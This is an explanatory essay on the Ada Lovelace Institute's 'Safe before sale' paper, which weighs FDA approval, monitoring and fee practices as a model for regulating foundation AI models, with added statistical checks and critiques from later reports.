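# The Ada Lovelace Institute's "Safe before sale" report on FDA lessons for foundation models

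## The FDA review process and the 2023 calls to copy it for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (December 2023) is a discussion paper on how governments might regulate foundation models. These are AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies use to build many other products. The Institute is a British research body that the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018. Merlin Stein, a doctoral candidate at the University of Oxford, and Connor Dunlop, the Institute's lead on EU policy, wrote the paper. They ask what regulators of complex AI systems can learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and many medical devices may go on sale, and especially from how it handles the riskiest devices.

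The comparison with the FDA was already popular. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, testified at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023 beside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM (official record: *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). His first priority, as Stein and Dunlop quote it, was "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". According to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing*, Marcus wanted a new federal agency that could review systems before release, monitor them in use and recall flawed ones. In written answers a month later, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), he added that the companies should pay for inspections, such as random or periodic audits.

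Stein and Dunlop also cite the prominent AI researchers Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal as supporters of FDA-style oversight for new models. Both appeared before the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked for evidence on how to hold AI developers accountable, 43 submissions mentioned the FDA as an inspiration. But Stein and Dunlop complained that such calls rarely explained how a process built for drugs and devices would apply to a general-purpose model.

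"Safe before sale" draws on a literature review and 20 interviews: nine with civil society organisations, six with experts on medical software regulation, three with leading AI labs and two with outside AI evaluators and auditors. The report acknowledges that the sample was small and that many interviewees may strongly support an FDA model. These limitations matter most for its judgement that the FDA's methods reduce risk, because the interviewees who knew the agency best included some of its former leaders.

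"Safe before sale" does not cover international governance, the regulation of AI in medicine or the political economy of the FDA, meaning the incentives in Congress, industry and the public that shape what the agency can do. It also takes no position on whether the FDA's approach is the best one for foundation models, or on whether AI needs its own agency. Leaving out the politics is probably the most serious of these omissions. The paper lists why the FDA is able to be so cautious as an open question, and a country could copy every FDA procedure and still lack whatever makes companies submit to the agency.

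### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much control it thinks they need. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, makers of Class I devices face only general controls, which require them to register with the agency, follow good manufacturing practice and report adverse events (harms or malfunctions associated with a product in use). A manual toothbrush is exempt from some of these. Class II devices also face special controls, usually written for one type of device, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III covers devices that support or sustain life, or that may present an unreasonable risk of illness or injury that general and special controls cannot address. These devices normally need pre-market approval, which means the maker must give the FDA evidence that the device is safe and effective and may not sell it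 until the agency approves it.

According to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, a device of a kind not on the market before 28 May 1976 automatically starts in Class III, whatever its risk. If the device carries low to moderate risk, its maker can get it out of Class III by requesting De Novo classification, through which the FDA places a new type of device in Class I or II. If a similar device is already legally on sale, the maker can instead seek 510(k) clearance by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to the older one, called the predicate.

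### The five steps, through an invented example

Stein and Dunlop describe a simplified version of the full process for a new Class III product in five steps, drawing on both drug and device practice. Their hypothetical example is software that uses a neural network to find a suitable vein and guide a human or robotic arm to it to take blood.

In the first step, discovery and development, the developer works out the product's risk category, tests the software internally and documents its data and algorithms in a quality management system, an inspectable record of how the company designs, tests, makes and changes the product. The FDA gives advice at this stage. The second step is pre-clinical research, which for a drug is mainly animal tests. The developer proposes endpoints, the outcomes that will decide whether the product counts as safe or effective. The FDA must approve the endpoints and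 review the results before trials on people can start. Software that automates an existing procedure, like the blood-taking product, would usually skip this step.

Clinical research is the third step. An ethics board and the FDA examine the trial design, then an independent contractor runs the trial. Drug trials grow in stages, from fewer than 100 people to as many as 3,000. The imaginary blood-taking company asks the FDA to accept observational studies in place of randomised trials, then tests its software at 15 sites with 50 patients each. It aims to prove that the software is 98% accurate and shortens waits at clinics, and it reports no significant adverse events.

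"Safe before sale" does not calculate how much such a trial could establish, so the calculations here are additions. If the software succeeded with 98% of the 750 patients, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 97% to 99%. To show with the same confidence that its true accuracy was at least 98%, it would have to score about 99% in the trial. If none of *n* patients suffers a serious event, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is roughly 3/*n*, so a trial of 750 patients could rule out only rates above about 0.4%, or one in 250. Software that seriously injured one patient in a thousand would still have a 47% chance of completing the trial without seriously injuring anyone.

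Both calculations treat the patients as independent. If the software did worse at some sites than at others, for example because of lighting or the mix of patients, the real uncertainty would be larger. At a single site, 49 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 90% to nearly 100%. The claim about waiting times is even less certain, because without a randomised comparison the queues might have shortened for some other reason.

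In the fourth step, FDA staff review the evidence, sometimes inspect the developer's records and premises, and either approve the product or ask for more evidence. Stein and Dunlop mistakenly write that an advisory committee of outside experts decides on approval in novel, high-stakes cases, and in their example the FDA delegates the decision to one. Chester, in *Advisory Committees*, an article on the FDA's site, explains that the committees can only make recommendations, which the agency need not follow. The difference matters to anyone copying the arrangement because the regulator remains responsible for the decision.

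The fifth step, post-market monitoring, might reveal harms too rare for a 750-patient trial to detect. Each device carries a unique identifier so that investigators can trace a fault. The FDA also keeps a database of adverse events and can order recalls. In the example, a reported incident leads the FDA to inspect the company's emails and facilities. The agency also samples 1% of patient data every six months and interviews patients and staff at a randomly chosen site.

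Stein and Dunlop write that the FDA monitors medical software continuously, which seems to overstate ordinary practice. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes a system that evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Makers must report adverse events, but in September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee that performance. The FDA does have a newer tool for software changes, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022. A maker can submit a plan with its application that describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them, and can then make those changes without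 a new submission.

Stein and Dunlop use the term approval gate for a point in development that a product may pass only when the regulator accepts the evidence of its safety and efficacy. The five steps include one gate before trials on people and another before sale. In their account, an effective gate sits between the point where a risk first arises (risk origination) and the point where it spreads beyond control (risk proliferation), late enough for the regulator to identify the risk and early enough to stop it. For a device, the obvious place for a gate is just before sale.

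### How AI devices reach the market in practice

In August 2026 the FDA authorised the Aletta, a real counterpart to the invented example and the first standalone robot that can draw blood from a patient's arm without an operator's hands on it. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that the FDA used De Novo classification and attached special controls, the kind of requirement it sets for Class II. Stein and Dunlop had assumed the Class III route. The controls specify the performance and clinical tests that makers of later blood-drawing robots must carry out, and allow those makers to use the 510(k) route. That review is less extensive than the Aletta's and mostly requires them to show that their robots resemble it.

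Stein and Dunlop say in a footnote that only about 2% of medical software is in Class III. More recent figures are consistent with this. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analyses all 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. The list runs from 1995 to June 2026, and the agency describes it as incomplete. The review times in the last column come from an earlier set of 952 devices in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, and the figure for pre-market approval is based on only four of them.

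| Route | What the maker must show | AI-enabled authorisations, 1995 to June 2026 | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Substantial equivalence to a device already legally on sale | 1,553 (96.2%) | 134 days |
| De Novo | That a new type of device carries low to moderate risk | 40 (2.5%) | 264 days |
| Pre-market approval | Safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device | 21 (1.3%) | 349 days |

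Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, found the same 96.2% share for 510(k) in the list at the end of 2025. The Aletta's path is also common. Of the 40 De Novo grants in Alshahrani's count, 22 created product categories in which the FDA later cleared a total of 181 devices through 510(k).

The imaginary 750-patient trial is also far from typical. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI-enabled device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. The search misses trials that companies ran without registering or publishing them, so the true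 number is higher.

Stein and Dunlop deliberately chose the Class III route because they think foundation models are at least as new and complex as the devices that go through it, and that choice may still be right. But the FDA's record is limited evidence, because the agency's experience with AI consists overwhelmingly of comparing narrow products with earlier ones. A government that copied the whole FDA system, including 510(k), would get much lighter regulation than the five steps suggest. There is also little precedent for the technology itself. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no device using generative AI that the FDA had authorised for sale.

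### How the FDA got its powers, and the five features

The FDA gained its authority over drugs in stages, usually after people had died. Congress passed a first law against adulterated and misbranded food and drugs in 1906, but attempts to strengthen the agency failed from 1930 to 1937. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with an untested, toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 introduced review before sale. Around 1960 the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, which doctors elsewhere prescribed to pregnant women. Stein and Dunlop link the drug to deformities in 20,000 children and an estimated 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths. In 1962 the Kefauver-Harris amendments required makers of new drugs to supply substantial evidence that their products worked, as well as evidence of safety.

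Stein and Dunlop's history omits the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which is odd in a paper about devices because the automatic Class III rule comes from that law. They conclude that governments should act on AI before a comparable disaster. The advice is sensible, but their history offers little help in following it. Congress passed the 1938 Act only after a mass poisoning. Thalidomide comes closest to an exception because most of the harm happened abroad, but legislators still had a catastrophe to point to.

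Stein and Dunlop draw on the interviews and the literature to identify five features of FDA oversight that they credit with reducing risk. One is that scrutiny rises with a product's risk and novelty, so the agency spends most of its effort on the products it knows least about. Another is continuous contact with developers, from the first advice on risk category to inspections after sale. The FDA also has wide access to information, including trial results, patient data and in some cases internal emails, although it publishes only a summary of the safety and efficacy evidence after approving a product.

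The other features seem to depend heavily on the fourth, which places the burden of proof on developers. A company that cannot sell its product until it convinces the FDA has a strong reason to share what it knows. A former chief counsel of the agency told Stein and Dunlop that this gives industry an interest in educating the regulator about new technology. The fifth feature is a balance between innovation and safety. Software that controls a patient's oxygen might perform slightly worse than a skilled clinician and still deserve approval if it frees enough staff time to bring the treatment to more people. Stein and Dunlop argue that the FDA has earned its reputation by getting such judgements mostly right, and that this reputation persuades Congress to keep extending its powers.

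"Safe before sale" attributes the safety of most FDA-regulated products to the five features together rather than to any one of them. It bases this on expert opinion and the agency's history. It does not compare injury rates under heavier and lighter review, so its evidence cannot show how much protection a regulator would lose by adopting only some of the five.

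## Which parts of FDA oversight the authors thought would work for foundation models

Stein and Dunlop compare foundation models to Class III devices, which are complex and new, could do serious harm, and carry risks that experts are unsure how to detect and reduce. From their interviews and recent literature, they conclude that foundation models are at least as complex, more novel, and could do equally severe harm. The models also reach the whole economy. A fault in a popular model could spread to every product built on it, whereas a faulty device mostly endangers the patients who use it. They therefore argue that governments should regulate the two in a similar way. They think private insurance cannot replace this regulation because it copes badly with very large losses, such as those from nuclear waste and financial crises.

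"Safe before sale" relies mostly on warnings as evidence of severity. For example, it quotes the developer Anthropic, which had reviewed biological risks and feared they could materialise within two to three years. It also concedes that risk modelling for foundation models is "poor or non-existent". Its claim therefore concerns what such models might do and does not compare recorded injuries.

Stein and Dunlop compared the governance of GPT-4's development and release with FDA oversight, using dimensions from research on audits and regulation. They concluded that GPT-4's governance lagged on every dimension. Igor Krawczuk, an interviewee from the Lausanne Institute of Technology, described commercial practice at the time as "build, release, see what happens".

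The comparison rests on OpenAI's 2023 system card on GPT-4's risks and tests, the interviews, and Stein and Dunlop's judgement. They call it necessarily simplified, and another assessor might place GPT-4 differently on some dimensions. The chart's caption refers to "Class III drugs", but the FDA's three risk classes apply only to devices, so it is unclear which set of rules they had in mind. The overall result is still easy to believe, since OpenAI did not need regulatory approval to release GPT-4. But the comparison does not show that the FDA is the best model to copy. Stein and Dunlop say in a footnote that aviation and cybersecurity also offer lessons, and GPT-4 might have lagged behind those industries too.

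### Where the analogy weakens

The FDA can review a device before sale partly because the maker has to state what the device is for. Stein and Dunlop note that even software with many uses, such as a general program for dispensing drugs, can fit this system. Experts agree on how such a program could hurt someone, and every path to harm begins when the maker distributes it. For gene editing, which has very many possible uses, the FDA makes developers specify the intended ones and allows human trials only in the few cases where other treatments are riskier or much less likely to work. The developer of a foundation model cannot easily specify its intended uses, because much of the model's value lies in uses that other companies will find later.

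Stein and Dunlop use the example of a model that reinforces racial stereotypes to show how hard it is to locate the risk. The bias might come from the training data, from the way the developer cleaned the data, or from the model's weights (the numerical values it learns in training). It might also depend on who has access to the model and which prompts they are allowed to use. They suggest a series of tests along the supply chain, in which the data provider and the model developer would have to check for known forms of bias.

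The other example is GPT-4 writing code for phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up personal information. The risk may have originated in training, when the model learned to write code in general, or after release, when OpenAI allowed requests of this kind. It could then have spread through a leak of the model, a public chatbot, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model, or a product built on it. Stein and Dunlop pose these as questions without answering them. Testing the model would not answer them either, because code that copies a login page can serve a fraud or an ordinary web project.

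A regulator that acts before a model's release may not know what to look for. If it waits until companies have put the model into products, the risk may already have spread beyond control. Stein and Dunlop treat uncertainty about the risks as a reason to regulate foundation models like Class III devices, but FDA review works best when the reviewers know which harms to expect.

A large number of users makes the problem harder. The arithmetic here is not from the paper. The invented 750-patient trial could not rule out a serious harm rate of up to about 0.4%, which would mean 400,000 people harmed among 100 million users. To rule out a rate above one in a million, which would still mean 100 people harmed, a trial would need about three million participants and no serious harm to any of them.

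A trial of a general-purpose model would also have to include the uses that turn out to matter. If one user in a thousand asks a model about drug doses, that would be 100,000 people among 100 million, yet there is a 47% chance that 750 randomly chosen users would include none of them. This kind of calculation doesn't work for phishing, where a single user can harm thousands of people who have never used the model.

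### Risks that the FDA overlooks

Stein and Dunlop found three main limitations in the FDA's record and proposed a remedy for each. The first is that the agency focuses on whether a product could endanger someone's life, and pays less attention to whether poorer patients can afford it or to discrimination that a trial may not reveal. One medical program estimated patients' needs from past healthcare spending, and so systematically misjudged the needs of Black patients. The FDA also judges a product against its maker's claims. A company that claims accuracy only for people over 60 does not have to show that its software works for anyone younger.

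Another weakness is that 510(k) clearance compares a new device with an older one, which may itself have reached the market by resembling a still older one. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe how small differences in technology or use can accumulate through repeated clearances. *Left to Their Own Devices*, an article on failures in device review, traces one such chain. In 1995 the FDA cleared a system that tested for illicit drugs. That system was the comparison for software cleared in 2005 that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, and the software was the comparison for a 2008 test that identifies where a tumour started. The three were linked because each used a computer program to compare samples with a database.

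AI devices could drift in the same way. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 155 AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. Their makers used 141 different older devices as the main comparison, and about a third of those older devices did not use AI. Comparing a new device with one that does not use AI is unlikely to reveal much about faults specific to machine learning, though this does not show that any of the new devices was unsafe.

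Stein and Dunlop draw on proposals by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha to address the risks that the FDA overlooks. Developers would have to carry out impact assessments open to public comment, and independent bodies would monitor AI's effects on society. People would have rights to information, legal remedies and a part in public decisions, even if they could not prove that AI had harmed them personally.

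Impact assessments would probably help with discrimination, because someone would have to look for it, but they would do little about drift. An AI regulator could also face drift if it let developers justify each new model by its similarity to the last. Stein and Dunlop propose extra safety checks when a developer makes a substantial change that it had not announced in advance. But drift happens through small changes, and each one might fall below that threshold. A full review after a fixed number of comparisons would address drift more directly, though they do not suggest one.

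### Compliance costs and small firms

A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars. Stein and Dunlop say that only large corporations can afford the FDA's approval process, which can lead to monopolies, high prices and research that favours the most profitable products. To avoid this in AI, they suggest lighter requirements for small companies with few users, faster procedures for clearly beneficial systems and practical help with regulation. Their main example is the European Medicines Agency, which has an office that advises small and medium-sized firms and offers them reduced fees. They write that this support helped raise the approval rate for such firms from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020.

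The two figures match EMA's *Success rate for marketing authorisation applications from SMEs doubles*, but they are weak evidence that the help worked. The 2020 rate reflects 16 favourable recommendations, which implies only about 18 outcomes, and the rate swings widely with so few. It was back at 42% in 2022, with five favourable opinions, four unfavourable ones and three withdrawn applications, according to EMA's *SME office annual report 2022*. In EMA's *SME office annual report 2024*, it was 87.5%, based on eight outcomes.

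Longer periods are more informative. The news site Science|Business reported a rate of 49% for 2007 to 2010 and 62% for 2011 to 2014 in *Incentives help biotech SMEs to greater success in drug approvals*. EMA (2026) reported 64% for 2021 to 2025. So 2016 was an unusually bad year, and the long-run rate has barely changed since the early 2010s. The office opened in 2005, so it is unlikely to explain a sudden jump after 2016. The rate also covers only firms that applied, so it doesn't measure how many gave up earlier because of the cost.

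The largest barrier in AI is the price of the computing power needed to train a leading model. Few companies can pay it, and even excellent help with paperwork would not change that. Such help would be more useful to small firms that build applications. The other suggestions also have risks. A model with few users could still be dangerous if some of them were criminals. Faster procedures would need careful limits, since 510(k) is itself a faster procedure and drift is one of its drawbacks.

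### Reliance on industry expertise

When a product is new, the people who understand it best often have ties to the companies that make it. Stein and Dunlop report that about 25% of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest "in the past five years", but the article they cite appeared in 2008, so the figure is much older than that phrase suggests. In principle the FDA excludes members with conflicts, but it regularly waives the rule because it depends on their expertise. Outside consultants can have conflicts too. McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while drug companies were paying the firm to help them sell opioids.

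Stein and Dunlop again point to the EMA, whose board members and experts may not have financial or other interests in the industry they oversee. The agency publishes the experts' CVs and declarations of interest. Disclosure makes conflicts easier to spot, but regulators still need independent experts to replace those with conflicts. When such experts are scarce, a regulator may waive even a strict rule, as the FDA has done.

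In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a US research group that studies the power of technology companies, warned that limits on moving between government and industry can also stop regulators from hiring the best people. It also identified a conflict of interest particular to AI. Auditors will probably need cloud computing to test models, and the main US providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) sell AI products that would need oversight.

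Stein and Dunlop suggest giving outside evaluators access to federal computing infrastructure, which would reduce this dependence. They also want governments to build up a body of independent academic and public-sector experts. This would address the cause of the problem but take far longer than a disclosure rule.

### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute (2024) also doubted that FDA-style approval suits foundation models themselves. In late 2023 it brought together former officials, academics, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss an "FDA for AI". It set out the objection in a January 2024 memo of highlights from the discussion, and repeated it in the full report that August. The institute notes that participants did not always agree.

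The objection is that the FDA's methods work best for a particular application, where a regulator can check whether the product is safe and does what it should. Nobody knows the full range of uses of a foundation model, so listing its possible harms in advance may be intractable. Testing whether it works is also difficult, as the AI Now Institute points out, because makers of general-purpose systems seldom make claims specific enough to test. For foundation models, the institute suggests looking instead to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. At a minimum, it wants developers to document these models and their training data. However, a note in its *What does the FDA do?* suggests that the FDA's files on suppliers of drug components may be instructive for foundation models.

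Stein and Dunlop had already proposed a two-stage review that partly meets this objection. Outside experts and the regulator would first explore the model for harms, without a complete list to check against. Existing regulators in each sector would then approve particular high-risk uses. The FDA similarly requires further approval when a company puts off-the-shelf software into a product whose failure could have severe consequences, unless the FDA has already approved the software for that setting. A model that had passed its first review would still need an energy regulator's approval before a company used it in a critical energy system.

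The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now both want strict review of risky applications and better documentation of base models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent inquiries would have provided, because Sarah Myers West of AI Now was interviewed for "Safe before sale", reviewed it, and co-wrote the introduction to AI Now's report.

It is still disputed whether a regulator should be able to block the model itself. The racial bias example supports AI Now's position when the model is used in a product such as a hiring tool, because a regulator can test that tool on the jobs and applicants it is meant for. The phishing example supports Stein and Dunlop's position, because a criminal will not ask a sector regulator for approval, so a check on applications comes too late. A regulator could justify blocking a model without listing every harm, by testing for a few severe ones and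 refusing approval if it found them. But passing those tests would mean much less than FDA approval does, because it would not show that the model was safe or effective for any particular use.

Much depends on how well exploratory testing works, which Stein and Dunlop list as an open question. Seven months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the question in *Under the radar?* (2024), for which researchers reviewed the literature and spoke to model developers, outside evaluators, academics and civil society groups. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the researchers found that evaluations of a model are useful but cannot on their own establish that the products built on it are safe. This supports reviewing applications separately and suggests that regulators should be cautious about what a pass at the model stage proves. *Certified Safe*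 (2024) argues for seriously considering approval regulation for the most advanced models, but it also recommends that governments take preparatory steps before applying such regulation.

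## The recommendations on approval gates, information access, monitoring and fees

The two-stage review of models and their uses is part of a larger set of 16 recommendations. "Safe before sale" names an FDA practice behind each one except the last, which covers legal liability. The paper arranges the recommendations by stage of the supply chain, from chips and data to finished applications. The table groups them by function instead.

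| Function | Recommendations | FDA practice behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | Approval before a foundation model's general release; third-party audits, with sandbox tests as an option; approval of risky uses by existing sector regulators | Clinical trials, outside evidence of efficacy, quality management systems, extra review of off-the-shelf software in critical settings |
| Information | Notice of large training runs; documentation of models and datasets; telling users which model a product is built on; powers to investigate, with whistleblower protection | Early consultation with developers, unique device identifiers, quality management systems, checks on software of unknown origin, wide access to information |
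| Monitoring | Tools to detect a model's output; records of planned changes; a complaint channel; an ombudsman; incident and near-miss reports; withdrawal of harmful models; duties for companies that host models | Adverse event reports, change control plans, audits triggered by concerns, recalls |
| Money and liability | Funding comparable to other safety regulators, partly from industry; clearer liability along the supply chain | Mandatory fees (none named for liability) |

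### One model's path through the scheme

Suppose a company plans to train a large general-purpose model that a grid operator will later want to use to help balance the electricity supply. Under the recommendations, the company would notify the regulator before training began, describe the computing power and data it planned to use, and keep reporting during training. The data centre would check its customer's identity and help the regulator track the chips. The company would also write a model card, which sets out the model's design, tests, intended uses and risks, and a datasheet on how it collected and processed the training data. The public would see a description of the data, while regulators or researchers could examine the data itself under strict security.

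Once the model was built, the company's staff would red-team it, attacking it to find dangerous behaviour, and disclose the results. An independent auditor would test specific claims, such as that the model works equally well for different groups of users. The regulator could also ask for a sandbox, a small trial in realistic but controlled conditions. Until there were enough auditors and sandboxes, the regulator might allow only structured access, for example by vetted researchers.

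The regulator would receive all this evidence and could consult outside experts and members of the public before deciding on general release. The grid operator would then need the energy regulator's approval. It would have to assess whether the model was safe in that setting, what safeguards it needed and how it might affect society. The review should be much easier than starting from nothing, because the model would already have passed the first gate.

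The recommended independent audit goes further than the FDA practice it is based on. A company that wants FDA approval usually hires the contractor that runs its trial. Stein and Dunlop call the result third-party evidence, but they also argue that audits by a developer's own contractors have consistently been worse than audits by accredited third parties or governments. By that standard, much of the FDA's evidence comes from the weaker kind of source, so we can learn little from the agency's record about how well independent AI audits would work.

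### Where the main gate goes, and what opens it

Stein and Dunlop put the main approval gate just before general release because release is the most obvious point at which risks can spread. At the gate, the developer can still fix or withhold the model, and the regulator can draw on everything it has learned since the training run began.

Approval before release comes too late to prevent some harms. A developer could use a model internally without releasing it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, also point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little danger that anyone will steal and use it, whereas a thief could steal the weights of an unreleased model. (Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, wrote one of the FDA histories that Stein and Dunlop cite.) *Certified Safe* would therefore require approval before training as well, while Stein and Dunlop ask only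 for notice and information at that stage.

In 2023 there was no agreed way to show that a foundation model was safe. Stein and Dunlop therefore propose starting with lighter approval requirements and stronger transparency, and letting developers submit exploratory evidence. The regulator would set fixed thresholds once international standards and benchmarks existed, and update them through binding guidance, which is quicker than new legislation. The FDA treats unfamiliar medicines similarly. It starts with a broad criterion, such as that the product does not harm the body, and makes it more specific as evidence comes in.

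In the meantime, the regulator would have no clear basis for refusing a model, because developers would have to prove safety before anyone had said what counts as proof. A regulator that refused a model without a standard would look arbitrary, and one that never refused any would in effect be running a disclosure scheme. Carpenter and Ezell offer some support for starting this way. Federal drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products but no veto over new drugs, and regulators can learn from lighter rules what stricter ones should contain. But Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that the worst AI harms might be hard to reverse by the time regulators had learned this.

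Stein and Dunlop leave open which models the approval gate should cover. They suggest sorting models into tiers, based partly on features known in advance, such as how general a model is and how the developer will distribute it, and partly on how many people and applications use it. Usage figures would help a regulator decide which existing models to re-examine, but they are little help at the gate because a new model has no users yet.

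A threshold based on computing power avoids that problem, and *Certified Safe* sets one at 10²⁶ operations. But *Certified Safe* concedes that such a threshold loses its meaning as training methods improve. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was outperforming the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

### What the regulator could see

Advanced chips usually carry unique numbers already, so a regulator could create a register and update it whenever a chip changed owner. The register, together with identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, would help reveal large unreported training runs. It would be much less useful for spotting later changes to a model, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) needs only a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

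A register also cannot show what a company is doing with its chips, so Stein and Dunlop want regulators to have powers to inspect premises, demand documents and make developers produce new evidence. Using these powers requires staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that bank regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter. No similar oversight of AI developers existed when Carpenter and Ezell wrote.

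Developers would hand over trade secrets, so the law would have to require the regulator to keep them confidential. Companies could also use trade secrecy as an excuse to withhold safety information. Stein and Dunlop recognise this conflict but leave regulators in each country to resolve it.

The main argument for protecting whistleblowers is that companies can fool inspectors. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions in laboratory tests but not on the road. According to *Certified Safe*, the company gave regulators misleading technical explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told the regulators about the devices. Stein and Dunlop would protect academics, contractors and auditors as well as employees. They warn that similar laws in other sectors have been ineffective, and recommend covering people broadly and explaining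 clearly how the protection works.

### Monitoring after release

If an engineer overruled the model's recommendation to disconnect a line that supplies a hospital, and no harm resulted, the grid operator would still report a near miss. The developer, which might supply the same model to other utilities, would have to correct the fault if it could and report a serious incident to the regulator.

Reporting near misses comes from aviation, where Stein and Dunlop say incident monitoring helped cut fatality risk by 83% between 1998 and 2008. That figure does not separate the effect of reporting from everything else that changed in the industry over those years. Reporting rules are hard to write because they must be specific enough that developers cannot claim ignorance, yet flexible enough to cover harms nobody foresaw. UK device regulators address this by publishing examples of indirect harms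 to look out for.

An AI ombudsman would take complaints from people harmed by a model, who may have no dealings with the company that built it. The government could pilot this cheaply. A pattern of complaints or a warning from a recognised independent organisation could trigger an audit, as could an update that went beyond the changes the developer had recorded in advance.

Stein and Dunlop also want developers to supply tools that distinguish their models' output from other content "with a high degree of reliability". They rely on a report in which the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, judged this technically feasible. *Certified Safe* is more doubtful and cites research suggesting that AI-generated text is already difficult to identify reliably.

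The FDA's follow-up after approval is weaker than its reviews before sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had promised 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. A company has a strong reason to cooperate while it waits for approval, but much less reason once its product is on sale. An AI regulator that granted approval on limited evidence in exchange for promises of later monitoring would probably need to penalize companies that broke them.

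### Withdrawing a model

In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the remaining Elixir Sulfanilamide, and they recovered 234 gallons, according to *Certified Safe*. The stock was limited, so each bottle recovered reduced the remaining danger, whereas deleting one copy of a model's weights leaves all the other copies working.

If customers reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off. The grid operator would then need another way to do the same work, so the energy regulator should probably ask for a fallback before it approves the use. But if the weights have been released for download or leaked, removing the file from a hosting site doesn't affect copies on private computers. Stein and Dunlop want developers, deployers and hosts to restrict or retire harmful models, but they list the feasibility of FDA-style recalls as an open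 question.

A withdrawal order would still have some effect, because most law-abiding businesses would stop using the model, but it would have the least effect on criminals, who are the main concern in cases such as phishing. That is a good reason to demand more evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model through its own servers. Stein and Dunlop do not make this argument directly, but they suggest that tiers should reflect how a model is distributed, which would allow for such a requirement.

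### Who should pay the regulator

Stein and Dunlop want an AI regulator to have at least as much money as regulators in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. When they wrote, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the country's Office for Nuclear Regulation had about £90 million and 700 staff. They suggest that AI developers above a certain size should pay part of the cost. Industry fees covered about half of the FDA's roughly $8 billion budget in 2023 and supplied 80% of the European Medicines Agency's funding. They think fees would give the regulator a stable income that does not depend on political decisions.

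The recommendation on fees is hard to reconcile with another claim in "Safe before sale", that oversight uncovers more risks, and more significant ones, when it does not depend on industry for expertise and funding. If that holds generally, industry fees would probably weaken an AI regulator too.

The evidence cited for the claim comes from research on auditors. A company can often replace its auditor with a more lenient one, and may buy other services from the same firm. By contrast, a company that pays a fee fixed by law cannot choose its regulator, and it pays whether or not the regulator grants approval. The auditing studies are therefore weak evidence against statutory fees.

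Industry can still gain influence through the conditions attached to the money. According to *Certified Safe*, FDA user fees generally serve specific goals, such as reducing the burden of the approval process. When Congress introduced drug user fees in 1992, the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions in return. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, it counts more against the deadlines than against the fees, since an agency funded entirely by taxes could also rush to meet a target.

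Fees pose an additional problem in AI because few companies would pay them. If five developers supplied half of a regulator's budget in equal shares, each would provide a tenth of it, and a threat by one of them to leave the country would have some influence on the regulator. Fees seem defensible if legislators set them without negotiating terms with the companies, let the regulator spend them on monitoring as well as approvals, and replace the lost revenue when a company leaves.

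### Two replies from 2024

Carpenter and Ezell find that drugs meet conditions for approval to work that advanced AI may not. A drug is a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients all concern the same product. A model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new software, and it is then hard to tell whether the old test results still apply or the model has become a new product that needs approval.

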